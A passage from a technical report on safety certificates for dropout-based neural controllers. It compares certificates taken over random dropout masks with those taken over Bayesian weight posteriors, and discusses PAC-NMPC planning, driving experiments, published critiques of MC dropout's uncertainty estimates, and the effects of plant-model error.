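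In their other experiment, the car reacted to its own uncertainty. It approached a stationary vehicle from 40 metres away, slowed down if the decision confidence fell below 0.7, and braked and called for a human driver if it fell below 0.6. It also slowed down if mutual information, another measure of uncertainty, was high. In unfamiliar conditions, these reactions raised the estimated safety from 0.00 to 0.90 (both ±0.05). In familiar conditions, the car completed its runs safely without handing over to a human. These results are for the network trained with variational inference, so they don't show that dropout would work as well.

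Michelmore and colleagues also point out that the images a car receives depend on all its earlier decisions. Estimates from another controller's runs can thus be wrong, since those runs may rarely reach the states that matter. Adding an emergency brake requires new simulations for the same reason.

### Masks inside a planner's bound

*RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Polevoy, Capalongo and colleagues, 2026) puts dropout in a different part of the control system. PAC-NMPC (probably approximately correct nonlinear model predictive control) keeps replanning, like the model predictive controller described earlier. It chooses each plan by minimising statistical upper bounds on the expected cost and on the probability of violating a constraint, such as a minimum distance from obstacles.

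A plan that looks only about a second ahead can lead into a dead end. The researchers therefore trained two networks by reinforcement learning, one to choose actions (the actor) and one to estimate the future cost of an action (the critic). Together they estimate the cost of reaching the goal from the end of a planned path. Both networks have two hidden layers of 256 units and a drop rate of 0.1. The planner simulates many noisy trajectories and evaluates the end of each one with a new dropout mask. It has to run the networks once per trajectory anyway, so the masks require no extra passes. The action the robot executes is computed from the planned inputs and a correction for deviations from the planned path, without a dropout mask.

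Let $\nu$ describe the random distribution of plans under consideration. The planner has $M$ trajectories from each of $L$ earlier distributions $\nu_i$. If $J_{ij}$ is the cost of trajectory $j$ from distribution $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is how much more likely its plan is under $\nu$ than under $\nu_i$, the upper bound on the expected cost is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha LM}\sum_{i,j}\psi(\alpha w_{ij}J_{ij})\;+\;\frac{\alpha}{2L}\sum_i b_i^2\,e^{D_2(\nu\|\nu_i)}\;+\;\frac{1}{\alpha LM}\ln\frac1\delta,\qquad \psi(z)=\ln\!\Big(1+z+\frac{z^2}{2}\Big).$$

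The first term is a cautious average that uses a logarithm to keep a few very large values from dominating. The second grows with the largest possible cost $b_i$ and with the distance $D_2$ between the new distribution and the old ones. The third accounts for the finite sample. The stated guarantee is that the true expected cost is below the bound with probability at least $1-\delta$. Setting the cost to 1 for a constraint violation and 0 otherwise gives the bound on the probability of a violation.

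This bound is quite loose for rare events. The settings for the simulated car are $L=5$, $M=1024$ and $\delta=0.05$, so there are 5,120 trajectories. If all of them come from the distribution $\nu$ itself and none violates a constraint, the bound with $b_i=1$ and the best choice of $\alpha$ is still 0.034, whereas the rule of three gives $3/5120$, or about 0.0006. The bound's advantage is that the planner can reuse trajectories from earlier plans while it is still searching.

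To see what the masks contributed, the researchers optimised the bounds once with sampled masks and once without. They used a simulated one-tenth-scale rally car that had a laser scanner, planned 1.2 seconds ahead and replanned every 0.2 seconds. In each planning interval, they compared both sets of bounds with estimates from 1,024 trajectories, all with sampled masks. A violation means the estimate was above the bound.

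| | Expected-cost bound violated | Constraint bound violated |
|---|---|---|
| With sampled masks | 0% of intervals | 0.34% of intervals |
| Without sampled masks | 65.49% of intervals | 1.45% of intervals |

The first column shows that dropout shifted the mean predicted cost, since the average with masks was above the bound in nearly two thirds of the intervals. If dropout had changed only the spread of the cost, omitting the masks should have made little difference, because spread does not affect the expected value. The usual scaling does not prevent this shift, because it only approximates the average output of a deeper network.

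The second column is less obvious, since dropout in a cost estimate cannot make a car hit an obstacle. The definition of the constraint probably explains it. The 2026 article repeats this experiment from *Robust Perception-Based Navigation using PAC-NMPC with a Learned Value Function* (Polevoy, Gonzales and colleagues, 2023). In that paper, a trajectory also violates the constraint if the learned networks' estimate is worse at its end than at its start. The masks affect this part of the constraint. The newer method bounds this part separately, so the collision bound covers only the physical constraints.

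The reference estimates also used masks, so the experiment shows that the bounds account for the masks, but not that the masks describe the real uncertainty about the cost. Arguments for bounds of this type normally assume that $\nu$ and $\alpha$ are fixed before sampling, but the planner picks both to make the bound small on its samples. The violation rates were 0% and 0.34%, well below the 5% that $\delta$ allows, which suggests that the bound was loose enough to offset the effect of this choice in these simulations.

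In 100 cluttered environments, the car reached the goal 97 times, got stuck three times and never violated a constraint, while the actor network alone violated a constraint in 7% of runs. With no violations in 100 runs, the true violation rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. The comparison with and without masks measured only violations of the bounds, so it is unclear how much dropout contributed to the safe driving.

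Polevoy and colleagues state that each guarantee covers one short plan, given what the robot can currently see. The bound on the probability of a constraint violation averaged below 5%. A 20-second drive contains 100 plans, and multiplying 100 safety probabilities of 0.95 gives less than 0.01. Even that product would require a bound that holds at every state the car might reach and a total error probability that covers all 100 guarantees.

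None of these studies gives a certified bound over many steps for a controller that acts on the output of a randomly masked network. The two recursive methods come with proofs, but they were applied to random networks and controllers without dropout. The driving and navigation studies used dropout, but their results are statistical, and neither study used a single random mask to choose the action.

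## What a certificate over masks says, compared with one over a weight posterior

Several of the methods described so far came from research on Bayesian neural networks, where random weights represent uncertainty about which weights are right. A certificate for such a network can have the same wording as one for a dropout controller, such as "safe with probability at least 0.98", but the first probability is over the weight posterior and the second is over dropout masks.

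A dropout controller actually draws its masks with a random number generator. The figure of 0.9792 is how often those draws lead to a good outcome, just as 1/6 is how often a die shows a six. Calculating it requires only the weights, the mask distribution and the plant model, regardless of how the network got its weights. The figure can therefore be exact whether or not dropout has a Bayesian interpretation.

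A weight posterior describes belief. An analyst chooses a prior $p(w)$, the plausibility of each set of weights $w$ before any data arrive, and a likelihood $p(D\mid w)$, the probability of the data $D$ if $w$ is right. Bayes' rule combines them:

$$p(w\mid D)\;\propto\;p(D\mid w)\,p(w).$$

A posterior certificate bounds the total posterior probability of the safe weights. The model assumes that one set of weights is right, and the probability measures how sure the analyst should be that this set is safe, rather than how often a random draw is safe. It depends on the prior, the likelihood, and the approximation to the posterior. Large networks always need an approximation because nobody can compute their exact posterior.

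### One weight, two kinds of spread

A network with a single weight $w$ shows the difference. Its output is $w$ times the input, every training input equals 1, and each observation is the true weight plus normal noise with standard deviation 1. With a flat prior on $w$, the posterior after $N$ observations is a normal distribution centred on their mean $\bar y$, with standard deviation $1/\sqrt N$, which is 0.1 after 100 observations and 0.01 after 10,000.

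Now apply dropout to the input, with $d=0.2$. The output is $w/0.8$ with probability 0.8 and zero with probability 0.2, so its standard deviation is

$$|w|\sqrt{\frac{d}{1-d}}=0.5\,|w| .$$

The number of observations $N$ does not appear, and training does not introduce it, because minimising the squared error makes the kept output equal to $\bar y$, and hence $w=0.8\,\bar y$, for any $N$.

Suppose that $\bar y=2$ in both data sets and that an output is acceptable if it is above 1.9:

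| | 100 observations | 10,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the posterior | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Posterior probability that $w>1.9$ | 0.84 | above $1-10^{-22}$ |
| Standard deviation of the dropout output | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Probability that a random mask gives an output above 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Both probabilities are correct. After 10,000 observations, the analyst can be practically certain that the right weight is acceptable, but a network that keeps sampling new dropout masks will still output zero a fifth of the time.

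The posterior figures also depend on the assumed prior and noise level. Replacing the flat prior with a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1 lowers the figure after 100 observations from 0.84 to 0.79. Keeping the flat prior but assuming noise with a standard deviation of 2 lowers it to 0.69. The mask calculation for a trained network uses neither assumption.

### Drawing the weights while the controller runs

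Some Bayesian controllers draw a set of weights from an approximate posterior each time they act. A certificate computed from that same approximation, for example by summing the probabilities of weight boxes, then applies to the random draws the controller actually makes. It holds even if the prior was badly chosen and the approximation is poor, because the controller samples from the approximation, not the exact posterior.

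The certificate is informative about belief only if the approximation is close to the exact posterior. A common measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that two distributions assign to any set of weights differ by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$.

This margin can be wide. In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) fitted several approximations to a ten-weight regression problem whose exact posterior has a formula. The closest was a normal distribution with a divergence of 0.84, which gives a margin of 0.65. A proof that 99% of networks drawn from it are safe would guarantee only a 0.34 probability of safety under the exact posterior. The true gap is probably much smaller, but showing that would take a separate argument.

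Dropping a unit sets its outgoing weights to zero, so a distribution over masks is also a distribution over weights. A certificate over masks therefore always describes the weights the controller draws. Interpreting it as a belief about the right weights requires an argument that the mask distribution approximates a posterior.

### The argument for a Bayesian reading

Gal and Ghahramani (2015) gave such an argument in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. It uses variational inference, which picks the distribution closest to the posterior from a convenient family of distributions.

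1. Take a network with a normal prior over its weights, and assume that each observation is the network's output plus normal noise with variance $1/\tau$. (Gal and Ghahramani derive this model as an approximation to a deep Gaussian process, a distribution over functions built up in layers.)
2. Let the approximating family consist of dropout networks. Each random weight matrix is an adjustable matrix $M$ with randomly chosen columns set to zero, so drawing weights is the same as drawing a mask.
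3. Choose $M$ to minimise the KL divergence from this family to the posterior. Writing $r$ for the dropout distribution, that is the same as minimising
$$-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb E_{r}\big[\log p(y_n\mid x_n,W)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(r\,\|\,\text{prior}\big).$$
4. Estimate each average in the sum with one random mask. The sum becomes the ordinary dropout training loss.
5. Approximate the second term by a multiple of the squared weights. This is weight decay, a standard penalty that keeps weights small.

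After division by $\tau N$, the result matches dropout training with a weight-decay coefficient of

$$\lambda=\frac{q\,l^2}{2\tau N},$$

where a larger $l$ means a prior more tightly concentrated around zero. On this account, anyone who has trained a network with dropout and weight decay has already done approximate Bayesian inference, and only has to leave dropout on to use it.

Gal and Ghahramani recommend using the variance across forward passes plus $1/\tau$, where $1/\tau$ represents noise in the training observations. A controller does not add such noise to its action, so a mask certificate has to leave out the $1/\tau$ term.

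On ten standard regression data sets, dropout gave a higher likelihood to held-out observations than two other approximate Bayesian methods did. Likelihood is higher when predictions are accurate and have a suitable spread. But the held-out observations came from random splits of the same data, so the test does not show how the spread behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

They also tested a dropout controller that draws a fresh mask for each action. A simulated agent collected red circles and avoided green ones, choosing whichever action looked best under the current mask. This is a form of Thompson sampling, which explores by trying each action with the probability that it is the best one. The agent reached an average reward of 1 within 25 batches of training, compared with 175 for an agent that explored by occasionally moving at random. Varied actions help an agent that is still learning, but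 in a deployed controller the safety certificate has to bound that variation.

### A spread that more data does not reduce

The constant 0.5 in the one-weight example is the best-known objection to the Bayesian reading. Ian Osband raised it in a 2016 workshop paper, which Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, extend and correct. They analyse $K$ droppable units with equal weights, unscaled outputs and a constant target. In this report's notation, the variance after training is

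$$\frac{K\,q\,(1-q)\,\bar y^2}{(Kq+1-q)^2}.$$

It depends on the keep probability, the number of units and the size of the target, but not on the number of observations or how noisy they are.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version for any network with a fixed drop rate. Copying every training example ten times leaves the average loss of each possible network unchanged, so training has the same best solution and the spread stays the same. A posterior that counted the copies as new observations would narrow, by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$ in the one-weight example.

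They call the lemma "somewhat contrived", and it does hold weight decay fixed, whereas under Gal and Ghahramani's formula it should weaken as $N$ grows. But weakening it changes only the weights. The dropout probability stays the same, so the spread still need not shrink towards zero.

### Learning the drop rate

The main reply is that the drop rate should change with the data. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept that a network with a fixed rate can reduce its spread only by shrinking its weights, and that shrinking them too far makes it fit the data badly. They make the rate adjustable and add a term to the training loss that favours rates near 0.5. This term matters more in large networks and less as data accumulate.

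In a test with three hidden layers of 1,024 units, the learned dropout rates fell from near 0.5 with 10 data points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the spread of the outputs also fell. So the objection applies to dropout at a fixed rate, which most of the controllers in this report use, but not to every form of dropout.

A learned rate can overshoot, though. In the one-weight example, the rate that brings the dropout distribution closest to the posterior in the sense of variational inference is

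$$d=\frac{1}{1+e^{N\bar y^2/2}} .$$

With $\bar y=2$ and 100 observations, this is about $10^{-87}$. Dropout is then effectively off, and its spread is below $10^{-43}$, compared with 0.1 for the posterior. This happens because a dropped weight must be exactly zero, which is twenty posterior standard deviations from the mean. Dropping one unit in a large network changes the output far less, which may be why the rates in the experiment fell so slowly.

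*Deep Insights*, a chapter of Yarin Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis, proves for linear regression that the best drop rate goes to zero as data accumulate. This limit is correct because the posterior also shrinks to a point. But Osband and colleagues note that there is no guarantee of how fast a learned rate approaches zero, or how close the result is to exact inference before then.

The chapter also reports mixed results from choosing the drop rate by the variational objective. For two assumed noise levels, the objective agreed well with the likelihood of held-out data. For a third, the objective was best at a rate of 0.5, although the model predicted better without dropout. With a thousand times as much data, the two measures agreed again. Gal suggests, as one possible explanation, that the drop rate may be part of the model itself, in which case changing it would change the posterior being approximated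 as well as the approximation.

Learning the drop rate changes the mask distribution, so the failure probability has to be recalculated. Suppose learning lowered the four-unit controller's drop rate from 0.2 to 0.1 and left its unscaled weights unchanged. The failure probability at $x=1$ would fall only from 0.0208 to 0.0190. The decrease is small because kept units are scaled by $1/0.9$ instead of $1/0.8$, so keeping just the second and fourth units gives a push of 0.489, which is no longer enough to avoid failure.

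To adjust the drop rate by gradient descent, Gal and colleagues replace the mask's zeros and ones with random numbers between 0 and 1, most of them close to 0 or 1. A setting called the temperature controls how close they are. At a temperature of 0.1 and a drop rate of 0.2, about 7% of the numbers lie between 0.1 and 0.9. If the deployed controller still uses these softened masks, a list of $2^n$ masks doesn't cover its behaviour, though the interval for a free unit still does.

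### Isolated points and a continuous posterior

*Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) shows a gap in the derivation. The KL divergence from one distribution to another is defined only if every set with probability zero under the second also has probability zero under the first. In the one-weight example, dropout puts all its probability on the values 0 and 2. The posterior is continuous, so those two values together have probability zero under it, and the quantity that step 3 minimises is undefined.

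Gal and Ghahramani had dealt with this by replacing each isolated value with a very narrow normal distribution, and Gal's thesis offered a second repair that puts both distributions on a fine grid. With the narrow normals, the divergence exists but grows without limit as they get narrower. Hron and colleagues show that the growing part does not depend on the dropout weights. Subtracting it leaves the same finite quantity under either repair,

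$$\mathbb E_{r}\!\left[\log\frac{r(w)}{p(w\mid D)}\right],$$

where $r(w)$ is the probability of an isolated value and $p(w\mid D)$ is the posterior density there. They call this the quasi-KL divergence. Its gradients with respect to the weights match those of the original method, so the objection leaves dropout training as it was.

It does weaken the conclusion. An ordinary KL divergence of zero means that two distributions are identical, but the quasi-KL divergence has no such fixed minimum, so a low value does not prove a close match. Pinsker's inequality is no help either. The set $\{0,2\}$ has probability 1 under dropout and 0 under the posterior, which is the largest gap possible. Hron and colleagues leave open whether minimising their quantity gives a sensible approximation. (Ghahramani is an author of both the original argument and this critique.)

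They raise a more serious problem for one version of Gaussian dropout. Its Bayesian interpretation uses a prior proportional to $1/|w|$, which has infinite total mass near zero. For most common networks the posterior also has infinite mass, so it is not a probability distribution and a certificate over it would be meaningless. Cutting the prior off at very small and very large weights doesn't solve this. In a one-weight classification problem, the posterior mean can approach zero, any positive number or infinity, depending on how the two cut-offs move outwards.

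Le Folgoc and colleagues make a related complaint that ordinary dropout gives the true model probability zero, because none of the 1,024 masks in their ten-weight model gives the true curve. This doesn't distinguish dropout from a normal distribution, which also gives probability zero to any single point. The nonzero value they report for the normal distribution is a density. A fair comparison uses small neighbourhoods of the truth. A normal distribution gives every such neighbourhood positive probability, while dropout gives zero probability to a small enough one.

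Their other argument is stronger. Once training has fixed the weights, each remaining point is the same list of weights with some entries replaced by zero, regardless of the data. In the one-weight example with 10,000 observations, a weight of zero is 200 posterior standard deviations from the mean, yet dropout at a rate of 0.2 gives it a probability of 20%. Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest a different interpretation, in which each weight has an on-off switch in the prior and dropout never updates the switches from the data.

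A defender could answer that the distribution of outputs is what matters, since very different weights can produce nearly the same function. Experiments are needed to check whether the outputs behave as they should.

### Experiments on the spread of the outputs

Verdoja and Kyrki tested their formula with 500 units and 3,200 observations with a mean of 10. In one data set the noise had a standard deviation of 1, in the other 10. They then measured the variance over a million passes:

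| Drop rate | Predicted variance | Measured, low noise | Measured, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.076 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.214 | 0.249 |

With a flat prior, the posterior variance of the mean would be 0.0003 for the low-noise data and 0.031 for the high-noise data, a hundredfold difference. The dropout variance rose by 31% at most, so the results strongly support the main claim. Verdoja and Kyrki attribute the variance above their predictions to sampling noise, but a million passes would leave an error well below 1%. More likely, training left the weights slightly unequal, which increases the variance for a given total.

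They also trained a larger network with ReLU-like nonlinearities on noisy data with a constant mean of 0.5. When the last layer had a constant term, the spread vanished, because training set the weights to zero and fitted the mean with the constant term. Without that term, the spread was the same at every input and grew with the drop rate. On other functions, the spread grew with the size of the output. A steering controller of this kind would look more uncertain in a sharp bend than on a straight road, even if it had learned both equally well.

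*Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) compared dropout with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network on a wavy curve with one input. The training data had 15, 50 or 150 points and left a gap in the middle of the range. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 units and a drop rate of 0.15. The Bayesian network's weights came from a slow but accurate sampling method.

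Both Bayesian methods gave narrow intervals near the data and wide ones in the gap and beyond the ends, while the dropout intervals had roughly the same width everywhere. Retraining from different random starting weights changed the predictions but not this pattern. In a test with two inputs and a hole in the data, the dropout network made large errors inside the hole, but the spread of its predictions did not increase there.

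Combining dropout networks trained from different starting weights gave intervals much closer to the Bayesian ones, and the intervals were closer still when the networks were trained without dropout. This suggests that the useful variation came from the separate training runs rather than from the masks.

Gal and Ghahramani had gotten a different result when they trained networks with 1,024 units per layer on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Far beyond the data, the spread of their predictions kept growing with ReLU units but stayed bounded with tanh units, whose output levels off.

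The four-unit controller suggests how both results can hold. The standard deviation of its action is $0.31x$, which is zero at $x=0$ and largest at $x=1$, regardless of where its training data lay. This spread grows with the size of the signals that dropout switches off. ReLU signals often grow far from the data, so the spread there looks like growing uncertainty, but they need not grow in a gap in the middle of the data.

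Djupskås and colleagues say more experiments are needed before anyone rejects the method entirely. Their networks were small, and Gal's thesis recommends large ones for good uncertainty estimates. Still, it would be unwise to rely on the spread to warn of unfamiliar inputs without testing it on those inputs.

### What "safe with probability 0.9792" permits

None of this affects the mask certificate, which is not about belief. The conclusions an engineer can draw from it depend on how the deployed controller uses its masks.

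When the mask is redrawn before each decision, the certificate applies directly to that decision. From any state in $[0,1]$, the next state will be in the safe set with probability at least 0.9792. Past successes don't change the probability of failure, so a controller that has just made a thousand safe decisions at $x=1$ still fails the next one there with probability 0.0208.

If each vehicle in a fleet of 1,000 draws one mask and keeps it, about 21 of them will have a mask that fails at $x=1$, and those will fail there every time. Once a single vehicle has drawn its mask, whether it fails there is fixed, and 0.9792 is only a degree of belief that the mask is safe. The prior behind that belief is unusually secure because the probability of dropping each unit is known. The belief also changes with evidence. One safe step from $x=1$ proves that the mask is safe, while a safe step from $x=0.8$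 rules out only the mask that drops every unit, which lowers the probability of a failure at $x=1$ from 0.0208 to 0.0192.

If the controller averages several passes and the safe actions form a single interval, the certificate still gives a lower bound on the probability that the averaged action is safe, because the mean of safe actions is also safe. For two passes the bound is $0.9792^2=0.9588$, while the actual probability at $x=1$ is 0.9955. For 100 passes the bound falls to 0.12, although the controller almost never fails. If the safe actions lie in separate intervals, the certificate gives no useful bound on this probability.

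A certificate over masks supports no conclusion about the network with dropout switched off. In the earlier example of a car that can pass an obstacle on either side, every mask could steer safely to one side or the other, while the network without dropout steers between them and hits the obstacle.

### Wrong plant models and unfamiliar inputs

The certificate assumes that the plant model is correct and that the mask generator is unbiased. With the growth factor of 1.6 considered earlier, the controller that uses all sixteen masks would fail at $x=1$ with probability 0.072.

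Doubt about the plant is a proper subject for belief. Suppose an engineer gives the factor 1.5 a probability of 0.9 and the factor 1.6 a probability of 0.1. The overall probability of safety at $x=1$ is then

$$0.9\times0.9792+0.1\times0.928\approx0.974 .$$

This number combines the randomness of the dropout masks with judgement, and the verifier can certify only the part that comes from the masks. A posterior over plant models, like the one Wicker and colleagues used for their puck, would base the judgement on data.

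A posterior leaves out some uncertainty too. Le Folgoc and colleagues distinguish uncertainty within a model, which the posterior measures, from model discrepancy, which it doesn't. Discrepancy arises when no setting of the weights matches reality. If the right weight is 2 in dry weather and 3 in rain, 10,000 dry observations produce a posterior tightly concentrated around 2, and that confidence is misplaced when it rains.

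The mask certificate covers every state in $[0,1]$, including states that never occurred in training, which no test can do. But it assumes that the network receives the true state, which is not guaranteed for a controller that steers from images. An estimate made in one kind of weather also may not hold in another, and the driving controller was less safe in rain. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* lists changes in weather and camera setup among the common causes of shifts in input data, and notes that image classifiers are often highly confident about inputs unlike their training data.

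Suppose the four-unit controller's sensor reports half the true state. At $x=1$ the network receives 0.5, its push is half as strong, and the next state is $1.5-0.5S$. Only the four masks with $S$ of at least 1 are now safe. The failure probability rises from 0.0208 to 0.283, while the standard deviation of the action, which might be used to trigger an alarm, falls from 0.31 to 0.155.
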